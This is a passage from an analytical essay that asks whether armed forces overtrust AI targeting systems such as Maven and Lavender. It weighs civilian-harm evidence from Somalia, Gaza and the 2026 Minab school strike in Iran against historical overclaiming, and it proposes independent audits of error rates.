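A fairer comparison would start in March 2017, so that the looser rules applied throughout, and would separate the strikes that used Maven from those that did not. The first change would leave only nine months of data before Maven. The second is impossible for outsiders because the Pentagon classifies the number of AI-aided strikes. Shabibi acknowledges these problems and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish the role of AI from a large enough sample. The study's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced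 harm, is sound. Its other headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the dates but suggests that AI caused the rise, which the data can't establish.

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Neither the company nor the Pentagon has published measurements that support this.

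The comparison also depends on which count of the dead one accepts. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions there killed between 91 and 167 civilians from 2007 to 2025, while US forces have confirmed five deaths. Airwars relies mainly on local reports, some of which may be wrong or come from people with an interest in the outcome. But the military has rarely been able to visit the sites, and a count that rises only after an investigation will stay low if there are few investigations. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. By December 3, 2026, the command had acknowledged 106 strikes for the year.

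This is much the same problem as in Operation Haymaker, where the record looked better the less anyone investigated. Unlike in the truck campaign in Laos, nobody has published a spectacular total for outsiders to test. According to Manson, developers used Somalia partly because "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". These were evidently risks to the program. An error in rural Somalia was also less likely to come to light than one in a more closely watched war. Manson reports that Maven's first models were sometimes less than 10 percent accurate in unfamiliar terrain, though that figure may not apply to Somalia, the source of the early training video.

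### A vehicle at Barisha and a student in Iraq

Two individual strikes come closer to showing what the software contributed. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men. Their friend Barakat, who survived but lost an arm, told NPR that the three had been driving home from work at an olive press.

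The US military rejected Barakat's claim and has never released the results of a second review. If he told the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to assume that a vehicle near the raid belonged to the enemy. Analysts in Laos made a similar assumption about trucks, which was usually correct on the trail, but there was much less reason to make it near a village with farm workers on the road.

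The other strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in Iraq in February 2024. Schuyler Moore of US Central Command said that month that computer vision had helped identify the targets in a wave of more than 85 strikes. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars asked whether AI had contributed, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of its use at any point in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

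In that respect the record is worse than in Laos, where the Air Force could at least list the 2,586 strikes it had directed from sensor predictions in one dry season, so analysts could compare them with other strikes. If Central Command can't tell which strikes relied on Maven, it can't calculate the system's error rate in combat, even if it investigates every civilian death thoroughly.

### Lavender's error rate

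The evidence about Lavender is more detailed than that about Maven, but it comes mostly from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call. By their account, the system at one point marked 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged about 90 percent of them correct. The army then approved wide use of the list. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name and having "zero added-value as a human". The main purpose of this brief review was to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

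If the sample result applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly flagged. Sampling error alone makes that number uncertain. With a sample of 300 names, for instance, the true error rate could reasonably be from 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

Gaza's population is about 2.2 million, so 3,700 errors mean a false positive rate of about 0.17 percent. The weaker version of SKYNET, the American search for couriers in Pakistan, had almost the same rate, but perhaps one in 200 of its flags would have been right, compared with a reported nine in ten for Lavender. The difference comes almost entirely from the base rate. Tens of thousands of people in Gaza belonged to armed groups, so there were far more real members to find.

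The 10 percent figure may still be too low. The people who checked the sample were intelligence staff, who probably used much the same surveillance data as the software. One officer said that the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers in the training data. A checker who used the same loose definition would have counted such people as correctly identified. The officers also said that commanders changed the score needed to count as a target. If they lowered it to get more names, the additional names would have been less reliable than those in the sample. A phone can also change hands, in which case its location is no longer that of the person who was scored.

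At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If men and women were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, checking for women would remove perhaps half of the errors, but it could not remove any man the software had mistaken for a militant.

In a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database that cross-references intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Part of this is compatible with the officers' account, since a database can also rank people, and units can skip checks that the army requires. The denial that AI was used to identify militants is harder to accept, because in early 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals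 intelligence unit, had described in a public lecture a machine-learning tool for finding people who resembled known militants. His lecture does not establish how officers used such a tool after October 2023.

Later reporting disputes the emphasis on software more than the software's existence. In December 2024 the New York Times traced much of the civilian death toll to an order of October 7, 2023, which let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. Officers also often used phone activity in the wider neighborhood to estimate how many civilians were in a building. Even a perfectly accurate list of militants could have led to thousands of civilian deaths under limits that loose. The 37,000 figure counts flagged people, not attacks, and no public document matches Lavender's scores with particular strikes.

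Israel's kill claims can be checked against better evidence. In January 2025 its chief of staff said the army had killed nearly 20,000 Hamas fighters. That August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May. The military said the reported figures were incorrect. The named dead are a minimum, like the tank wrecks in Kosovo, because nobody can identify every fighter under the rubble. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that the army counted some people as fighters without identifying them.

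Lavender resembles SKYNET in its method and Haymaker in how the army may have counted the dead. It differs from Laos in that somebody took a random sample before relying on the system, which the Seventh Air Force never did with its truck claims. If the officers' account is right, the army knew that about one name in ten was wrong and went ahead. In that case its belief matched its measurement, so it was not overconfident in the score. It had decided how many innocent people it could put on a target list, and better calibration would not have changed that decision. Commanders would have been overconfident if they kept assuming a 10 percent error rate after changing the threshold, or treated the sample as a check on each name.

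### 13,000 targets in Iran

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. By the White House's count, it struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. These included more than 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air defense targets and 1,450 industrial sites. The White House described all the targets as legitimate. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools helped his staff "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds".

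The number of targets struck is a weak measure of success, as the number of fortified villages was in Vietnam, because it measures the attacker's effort. The 13,000 targets could include empty buildings and objects that aircraft had already destroyed, and the count doesn't show what Iran could no longer do after the strikes.

The pace alone doesn't prove that the reviews were careless. If 20 people shared 340 targets a day, each would have 17, or nearly half an hour per target in an eight-hour shift. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports roughly 1,000 suggested targets for the first day, which would leave the same 20 people less than ten minutes for each. The number of reviewers is not public, and planners may have examined many of the targets months earlier. A long review also helps only if the file is current, and the campaign's worst known error came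 from an outdated file.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had just begun sending pupils home. Airwars (2026) quotes a Red Crescent doctor who said that staff moved children to the prayer room after the first missile, and that the second hit that area too.

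Reports of the death toll differ. In March, Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report of at least 165 dead, and Turse (2026) gave at least 175 in *Pentagon Report*. Egypt Independent later cited a higher figure from Iranian state media.

| Source | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Michigan Public, March | at least 165 |
| Turse, March | at least 175 |
| Minab County prosecutor, April | 156, including a fetus |
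| Iranian state media, as given by Egypt Independent | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Airwars, October | 157 to 168, including 123 to 125 children |

State media probably reported the early total for all the dead, 168, as the number of children. About 40 percent of the bodies could not be identified at first, and the prosecutor lowered the official total from 168 to 156 after an investigation that included DNA tests. Airwars independently confirmed nearly all of the prosecutor's names. The remaining uncertainty is about a dozen deaths, and few of the kill claims from Laos to Kosovo had evidence this good.

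The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is also strong. Weapons specialists identified fragments said to come from the school as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile. The investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk hitting the adjacent base while smoke was already rising near the school. No other country in the war is known to have the weapon. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had reached the same conclusion, and The Washington Post (2026) confirmed this with an official and another source.

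### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building had once belonged to the base. According to Just Security, the site changed between 2013 and 2016. A new fence separated the school from the base, the watchtowers disappeared, and the public could now enter through three gates. The school also had blue and pink walls and a playing field marked out on its asphalt. Reuters found years of photographs of pupils online and an entry for the school in a business directory.

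The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still coded the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command. Officers there reportedly used that data to create the coordinates without checking it against recent images. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarizes, an analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

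That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and government auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report that analysts could not update all the information before the war began.

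A small share of outdated entries can produce many errors in a campaign of this size. If a share *r* of the buildings in a database changes use each year, and nobody updates the entries for *t* years, then

$$\text{share of entries out of date} = 1 - (1-r)^t$$

If one building in a thousand changed use each year and the database entries were ten years old, about 1 percent of the entries would be wrong, or 130 out of 13,000. The rate is hypothetical, and many entries were surely newer. But a commander who strikes ten times as many targets from the same database should expect about ten times as many such errors, however carefully the software ranks the targets.

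The closest precedent is from the Kosovo war, when an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 and killed three people. The CIA had chosen the building because it believed a Yugoslav arms agency had its headquarters there. The embassy had moved to the site a few years earlier, but the military's databases still showed it at its old address, so the checks that should have protected it failed. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target before the strike but could not stop it.

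Minab also resembles the case of the roadwatch teams in Laos, whose reports from the ground had little influence at headquarters. In both cases somebody had independent evidence, but the organization had no dependable way to get it to the people choosing targets. The North Vietnamese, however, hid their trucks and built new roads, whereas the school had stood openly in the same place for a decade and an internet search would have found it.

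### Staffing and the role of AI

Several people have blamed the loss of trained staff. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a dying career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. The Wall Street Journal reported that human review of lethal decisions was underfunded. In early 2025 the Pentagon also moved to close the offices it had set up to reduce civilian harm. These cuts make such an error more likely, but no public evidence connects them to this building. More staff would not have helped much if the 2019 note had remained in a separate tool. Shanahan did not think the state of the system excused a command that fails to check its intelligence.

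AI's role in the strike is the most disputed point. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to "human error in wartime". The New York Times (2026) also reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or data-processing programs had caused it, and that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Klare calls AI's role unclear, yet the same article describes the school as being on an AI-generated target list. Both statements can be true only if "AI-generated" means that software assembled or ranked entries that people had written years before.

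Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* goes further and argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since a program could have compared satellite images or searched the web. A program built to look up every target on a public map might well have flagged a school with its own website. But Maven was already in use on February 28, and the strike went ahead. Software that treats an old database as correct will rank a wrong entry among its targets and recommend a weapon for it. The former officials who told Semafor that humans were at fault may also have wanted to protect a program they believed in.

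Blaming only the humans or only the AI leaves out how the two worked together. People wrote the entry and failed to correct it, and officers may have trusted it more because it reached them through a modern system, though this is a guess. The West Point experiment measured automation bias as following the machine despite contrary evidence, and no report shows that anyone who approved this strike had seen the 2019 note or a recent photograph. The clearest overconfidence was institutional, in Central Command's plan to hit hundreds of targets a day from records whose age it either didn't know or didn't treat as a reason to check.

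### The unpublished review

An official quoted by Egypt Independent said that investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and that the delay since then came from a need to examine failures going back years. Yet Cooper told a House committee on May 19 that the investigation was still in progress and near its end. He conceded that the Minab incident "correlated with a US strike" but would not accept responsibility, and he described the site as an active base.

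In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school in Iran had been struck. It also reported that President Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us." On July 13 lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

The review could settle several questions that journalists can't. Target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, is optional under American doctrine, and it isn't clear whether anyone requested it for this building. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Maven's records, if they exist, could show whether the system put the school on a list, moved it up a list or only displayed an entry that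 planners had selected long before. The review might also establish how many missiles hit the school and who had received warnings about old data. On October 8, 2026, Airwars still listed the American position as "under investigation" and showed no civilian deaths conceded. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the review since.

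## Does the record predict overconfidence in AI?

Without a published error rate for Maven in combat, outsiders who want to know whether armed forces trust their targeting software too much have to reason from earlier programs. The argument runs like this:

1. Past programs reported more success than independent checks supported.
2. The excess came from scarce ground truth, staffs that assessed their own work, rewards for volume, and opponents who adapted.
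3. AI decision support operates under the same conditions.
4. Better AI does not remove their effect.

So institutions will trust the output of AI decision support too much unless someone outside the program checks it.

This is an argument from resemblance, so its conclusion is only probable even if every premise is true. An institution trusts a system too much when it acts on a higher success rate than an independent check would find. An army could make or avoid that mistake with excellent or poor software, depending on whether it knew how well the software worked.

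### Remembered failures and forgotten successes

A collection of notorious cases can't show how common overstated results are, because historians and journalists write more about programs that went wrong than about programs that worked. Suppose armed forces ran 100 targeting programs and 30 of them overstated their results. If someone wrote about 24 of those 30 but only 7 of the other 70, 77 percent of the published accounts would describe overstatement, compared with a true rate of 30 percent.

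Some programs did what their advocates promised. The sensors at Khe Sanh helped the defenders, and guided weapons became far more accurate. Between 1965 and 1968 American aircraft flew more than 800 sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam without bringing it down. In May 1972 a strike by 14 fighters with laser-guided bombs knocked out a span. A photograph of the gap confirmed the result independently of the pilots' reports.

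The selection can also hide cases of overconfidence, because people learn that a program overstated its results only if somebody checks. The truck claims in Laos came under suspicion partly because the CIA had its own estimates and North Vietnam's truck imports were roughly known. A program without such outside figures could have exaggerated its results for years, and historians could have recorded it as a success.

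It is fairer to choose cases by whether an independent check took place, whatever it found. In most such cases involving kill claims, the check found fewer kills than claimed. Checks sharply reduced the claims of British fighter pilots in 1940, Scud hunters in Iraq and NATO pilots over Kosovo. Mark's defense of the truck claims is the main exception, though he argued only that they were a reasonable starting point. Overclaiming is also easy to explain, since two pilots who fire at the same aircraft may each claim it, while few pilots forget to report a kill they saw.

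There is less evidence on detection, and it is more mixed. In 1969 the sensor analysts' truck counts closely matched what airborne controllers saw, at least for the convoys the controllers found. AI decision support mostly detects, identifies and ranks targets, so the part of the record that most resembles it is not the best documented.

### Bad strategy and bad reporting

The bombing of Laos might have failed even with perfect sensors. Many shells damaged trucks without burning them, and North Vietnamese forces in the South needed few supplies. John Arquilla, an American defense analyst, argues more broadly in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that bombing an enemy's homeland has seldom won a war by itself, from Korea to Iran, and that AI will not change this. If he is right, it is a mistake to blame the sensors for the outcome in Laos.

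A campaign can fail, though, while its staff reports honestly. Weak shells explain why trucks survived, but crews listed those trucks as destroyed because of the counting rule. The objection does reduce the harm one can attribute to overconfidence. In Laos, overconfidence probably helped to prolong a campaign that had other political reasons to continue. In an article that Georgia Tech (2026) republished, the political scientist Jon Lindsay similarly writes that lax Israeli rules of engagement probably mattered more than automation bias in Gaza.

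Establishing which conditions produced the overstatement is harder, because all four were present in Laos at once. Comparing other cases helps a little. The Royal Air Force let its pilots report their own victories, but their inflated claims did little harm because the controllers didn't rely on them. Ukraine rewards volume more openly than American commanders in Vietnam did, but its two-video rule makes it hard to invent a kill. In Operation Haymaker, the record could overstate success even without enemy deception, because the military counted unidentified dead men as enemies by default.

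These comparisons suggest that scarce ground truth matters most. Without checks, estimates could err in either direction, but rewards and self-assessment push them upward. Inflated figures do not last long when checks are easy and frequent. This interpretation rests on a handful of cases that differ in many other ways. If it is correct, the argument about AI depends mainly on how much ground truth armed forces now have.

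### What better cameras can establish

Armies and journalists have much more evidence about strikes than they had in 1971. Drones can watch a place for hours before and after a strike, and companies sell recent satellite pictures of most of the world. Outsiders identified the type of missile used at Minab and confirmed nearly all the names of the dead. The objection largely holds for fixed buildings, because an army or a journalist can usually find out what stood at a location and whether it is still standing.

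Cameras are less helpful for establishing who someone is. In August 2021 American drones followed an aid worker's car around Kabul for about eight hours because the military mistook him for an Islamic State operative. A strike then killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Margulies (2023), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, notes that the Air Force's inspector general blamed the error partly on a lack of high-resolution video. He also warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Sharper video might have revealed the children. But the analysts had already decided that the driver was a terrorist, so they saw his ordinary errands as preparations for an attack, and additional footage of errands would have given them more to misread.

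The air war against the Islamic State offers evidence on a larger scale. Azmat Khan of the New York Times and her team analyzed more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian deaths between 2014 and 2018. Suchman (2025) recounts in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* that Khan found repeated failures to detect civilians and to investigate on the ground. At the sites she visited, Khan documented death rates far above the official ones. The military had plenty of aerial video, but video becomes ground truth only when someone independent of the strike uses it to test what the planners believed.

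### Two meanings of accuracy

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, argues in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* that military claims to accuracy confuse how precisely a weapon hits its designated target with whether that target is a person or thing that an army may legitimately attack. Hitting designated targets more precisely does not make it more likely that they are legitimate.

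A calculation shows why this matters. If weapons hit legitimate and mistaken targets equally often, then

$$P(\text{legitimate target hit}) = P(\text{target is legitimate}) \times P(\text{weapon hits})$$

Suppose 70 of every 100 designated targets are legitimate and a new guidance system raises the hit rate from 50 to 95 percent. Hits on legitimate targets rise from 35 to about 67, and hits on mistaken ones rise from 15 to about 29, so 30 percent of hits are still on mistaken targets. Guided weapons do spare many people who live near a target, and a commander needs fewer weapons, but a higher hit rate does not show that the targets were correctly identified.

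Suchman finds the same confusion in the term "ground truth". In machine learning it often means the labels people attached to the training data. Maven's developers began with about 150,000 hand-labeled images in 38 categories, including "ISIS pickup truck". A camera can show a pickup truck, but a person had to decide what an ISIS truck looks like. A model that reproduced every label would score 100 percent when tested against those labels, even if it repeated all of the labelers' mistakes.

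Suchman's conclusion that automated analysis "can only" make such operations worse is too strong. Developers could use labels from captured vehicles or from site visits after a strike, and a model trained on those might identify targets better than people do. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone has done this. Suchman points out in *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”* (Issues in Science and Technology) that neither the Pentagon nor allied militaries publish the details needed to assess whether their systems' outputs are valid.

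### Where the old conditions hold

Self-assessment remains the norm, and in the United States it has probably become weaker. Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the Pentagon hired about 166 people after 2022 to work on reducing civilian harm and has since eliminated the positions. The pressure for volume is also clear, since Arquilla describes 1,000 targets an hour as an American goal.

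Adaptation varies more, since a missile crew can hide its launcher but nobody can move a runway. For this reason, Wood and colleagues object to arguments about military "AI" in general. They distinguish software that informs a decision from software that recommends one or carries it out, and warn that criticism of one kind may not apply to another. Predicting when an aircraft engine will need repair, which Arquilla says AI does very well, has little in common with the truck campaign, because a mechanic can check the prediction by inspecting the engine and no adversary is trying to deceive the software.

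The analogy with Laos is therefore close for software that searches for hidden launchers or rates people as militants. It is weaker for known buildings, where the main danger is an outdated record, and it hardly applies to maintenance.

### Soldiers who distrust the software

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an Israeli study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, directly challenges the conclusion. Researchers built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. Participants became less averse when the system explained its recommendations. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that simulations of decisions to use lethal force suggested people working with such software may sometimes ignore its data altogether.

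These results are hard to reconcile with the accounts of officers who said they had spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. A reader made this point in a comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) and wondered whether the participants had behaved differently because researchers were watching. Time pressure and orders could also explain some of the difference. An officer who would hesitate in an experiment may approve quickly when a superior has already declared the list good enough.

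People can also be averse to AI and overconfident in it at the same time. The experiments compared recommendations from AI with those from human analysts. Suppose each source makes 100 recommendations, of which only 50 are right, and officers approve 70 from the analysts and 60 from the software. The officers prefer the analysts, but they have still approved at least 10 wrong recommendations from the software. We can't tell whether they trusted the software too much without knowing how often it was right.

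Still, the study means that the argument can't rest on individual soldiers deferring to machines. It has to rest on how headquarters behave, and in Laos a headquarters kept trusting its figures although many of its own officers doubted them. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) essay makes a related distinction between how software affects the people who review its recommendations and how it increases the number of lawful targets an army can attack. Careful reviewers would address only the effect on review.

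### Data and judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), economist Avi Goldfarb and Lindsay offer a reason to expect that better software won't solve the problem. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape is a tank. Judgment means deciding what outcomes are worth, such as how much risk to civilians a tank justifies. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which increases the need for good data and human judgment, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

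They expect the value of automation to depend on the task:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

In war, the data tend to be poor and the judgments hard. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) conclude in *Prediction and Judgment* that relying more on AI will make people more important in war. They also expect a clever opponent to respond to good predictions by changing the problem, much as North Vietnam did by putting fuel into pipelines.

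The available data limits how accurate any software can be. Suppose 100 buildings have identical records, but 90 are barracks and 10 are schools. Even the most capable software can't distinguish them from those records alone. Its best estimate is that each building has a 90 percent chance of being a barracks, which is perfectly calibrated. Sparse data therefore guarantees errors but not overconfidence, which arises only if the software gives a higher probability or the commander treats 90 percent as certainty.

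More capable software can also go beyond the record. It can request a new satellite picture or search the web for a school's name, and at Minab either step might have been enough. So better AI helps when it can find the missing evidence, but much less when nobody has collected that evidence or the enemy has hidden it.

Goldfarb and Lindsay first made their argument in 2020, when most military AI classified images. Current systems also propose which unit should attack and with what weapon, which is closer to what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment. Even so, a model could not learn from more data how many bystander deaths a target justifies, because that is not a question of fact.

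### The human baseline

Comparing AI with perfection is unfair, because the people it assists make many mistakes. CNA, an American research organization that studies military operations, found that misidentification caused about half of all civilian casualties inflicted by US forces in Afghanistan (CNA 2018). In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a helicopter crew attacked a convoy carrying women and children because the crew thought they were preventing an attack. During the main fighting in Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 17 percent of American casualties.

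Those figures show that human error is deadly, but they aren't error rates. Ten fatal strikes caused by misidentification could have come from 100 identifications or 10,000. CNA recommended comparing how often autonomous weapons and other weapons hit the wrong people. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for decision support in combat. In the best-known figures, from 2024, soldiers did better than Maven, whose accuracy on tanks fell to 30 percent in snow, according to the Brennan Center. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, and current software may well beat most analysts on clear pictures of vehicles.

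If AI is more accurate than human analysts, commanders should probably use it, even if they trust it too much. Suppose a commander believes that the analysts are right 95 percent of the time, when they are actually right 80 percent of the time. Software that is right 90 percent of the time replaces them, and the commander believes it is right 99 percent of the time. The commander is still overconfident, but the gap between belief and accuracy has shrunk from 15 points to 9, and the number of errors has halved. The strongest objection to the argument from past programs is therefore that overconfidence in AI may persist and still do less harm than overconfidence in people did.

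That result could be reversed because analysts tend to make different mistakes from one another, while every copy of a model makes the same ones. If a model mistakes a certain kind of school roof for a barracks, it will do so on every base in the country, and a second copy will repeat the error. Once somebody notices the mistake, though, a single update can correct it everywhere.

### The defenders' best case

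Defenders of AI targeting can point out that having more information before a strike has already saved lives. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan paid more attention to civilians when planning operations, for instance by first studying normal daily life in an area. CNA's analysis suggests that civilian casualties fell without any apparent harm to the missions. Crootof adds that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians. Software could do in minutes much of the preparatory work that people did slowly.

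Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool of this kind from Palantir. Before a strike, operators must search within a chosen distance of the target for schools, hospitals and housing. The search always includes the military's worldwide list of protected sites. Because that list can be out of date, Palantir wants to add phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid groups, which staff could not review by hand fast enough during a campaign. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, supports such tools. He says planners told him in 2015 that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days.

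This is a strong case for using AI to look for reasons not to strike. How well it works depends on the search distance, additional data and number of checks that users choose, and a hurried headquarters can skimp on all three. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict thinks AI could help, but sees a tension between its speed and the time needed to understand who lives near a target. Deptula himself doubts that the tools would be useful in a war with China, with thousands of targets a day. They also can't prevent deaths that a commander has knowingly accepted, and Inside Story's review of Manson's book on Maven notes that not all civilian casualties result from errors.

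In 2021 Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary who had started Project Maven, called the idea that AI will improve target identification a "hypothesis" that was still "to be proven", but he thought there was a moral duty to pursue it. That position is reasonable and implies a duty to publish the test. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that states should have to demonstrate verifiably that their use of these tools complies with international law. Army Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, who works with AI, also defends the technology, arguing that people still check the intelligence and make the decisions. Yet in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), he warns that AI recommendations can create an "aura of probabilistic certainty" that encourages agreement instead of scrutiny.

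### Forecasting, where every prediction gets a score

AI can be very good at judging uncertain events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares AI forecasters, or bots, with human professionals on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally skilled, a gap at least that large would appear about 93 percent of the time, so the result is a statistical tie.

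| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a second comparison that supports the same conclusion. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record. The best individuals still have a small edge. Four of the ten Metaculus professionals ranked above every bot in the summer.

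Forecasters state a probability, the event happens or doesn't, and a rule turns the two into a score. One common rule is the Brier score, for which lower is better. If a forecaster says *p* and the event really happens with frequency *q*, the average score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The last term penalizes miscalibration and is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who says 90 percent about events that happen 60 percent of the time averages 0.33, which is worse than the 0.24 they would average by saying 60 percent.

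Scoring let everyone see that the bots were far behind the professionals in 2025 and had nearly caught up by 2026. Scoring alone did not make the bots good, since the underlying models also improved greatly over these two years. It also separated good bots from bad ones. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the top ten, though some of the top ten's advantage may be luck because they were picked for their scores. An army that buys targeting software without such a record can't tell whether it has bought one of the best systems or an average one.

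Targeting can offer similar feedback for some of its predictions. If software predicts that a convoy will reach a bridge by six o'clock, a drone can watch the bridge. Whether a man killed in a strike belonged to an armed group is much harder to settle. The strike may destroy the evidence, the army that fired has an interest in the answer, and nobody investigates most of the people the software did not flag. The feedback is therefore better for predictions about vehicles and buildings than for judgments about people, where errors matter most. Targeting also involves opponents who study the forecaster and change the outcome, which forecasting questions rarely do.

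### Results that would count against the argument

The argument is credible only if some result could refute it. Suppose independent investigators obtained the military's records and checked a random sample of targets that AI had helped to select. If the argument is right, they would confirm a clearly smaller share of those targets than the military had assumed, perhaps by ten percentage points or more. The conclusion would be false if the two shares were within two or three points of each other in several campaigns that nobody outside the military was checking at the time.

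If scarce ground truth is the main cause of the gap, armies should also have overestimated their success more against hidden launchers and suspected militants, where ground truth is scarcer, than against bridges and runways. Programs with outside assessors should have smaller gaps than programs without them. If they don't, outside checking is not the remedy it is assumed to be.

Comparing successive versions of the same software would test whether better AI fixes overconfidence by itself. If each upgrade brought the military's own estimate of its accuracy closer to what later investigations found, with no outsider involved, the claim that better AI leaves overconfidence in place should be abandoned. Continued secrecy would not be evidence either way, since an army might hide good results as well as bad ones.

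Even the Minab review could contain evidence against the argument. It might show that Central Command had estimated before the war how many of its database entries were out of date, and had planned its checks around that number. The command would then have expected errors of this kind but failed to catch this one, and its confidence in the target list as a whole might have been about right.

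## How such failures can be detected

Only people inside the US military could test whether Central Command's confidence in its Iran target list was justified. They would have to compare some of the entries with evidence that neither the software nor its users had produced. Several ways of doing this require few resources, and an armed force needs more than one because each misses errors that another would catch.

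### Comparing claims with outside totals

One check compares the number of claimed kills with the number of targets that existed. If the enemy started with at most *F*₀ missile launchers, has since gained at most *I* and still has at least *F*₁, then

$$\text{launchers destroyed} \le F_0 + I - F_1$$

Analysts can detect inflated strike claims without visiting the strike sites by comparing the claims with the number of launchers that could have been destroyed. Suppose intelligence puts the prewar fleet at 300 to 400 launchers, factories could have built 50 more, and satellites have photographed 150 different launchers since the last strike. Strikes can then have destroyed at most 300. If crews claim 420, at least 120 of the claims are false or count the same launcher twice. An American diplomat used the same reasoning to doubt Russia's claims about HIMARS launchers in Ukraine.

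This check catches only gross exaggeration. If crews had claimed 290 launchers but destroyed 50, the total would not have seemed suspicious. The check also can't show which claims are false. And staff can adjust the figures until they agree, as the planners of Commando Hunt VII did when they cut the tonnage destroyed and left the sensor counts unchanged. This is harder if separate offices record each figure, with its range, before anyone adds them up.

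### Auditing a random sample

An audit can measure the error rate itself. In an invented case, software makes 10,000 recommendations in a month. Auditors draw 200 of them at random, investigate each one thoroughly and find that 20 were wrong. Their best estimate of the error rate is 10 percent, but a different 200 would have given a somewhat different figure. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed error rate *p̂* in a sample of *n*, its limits are

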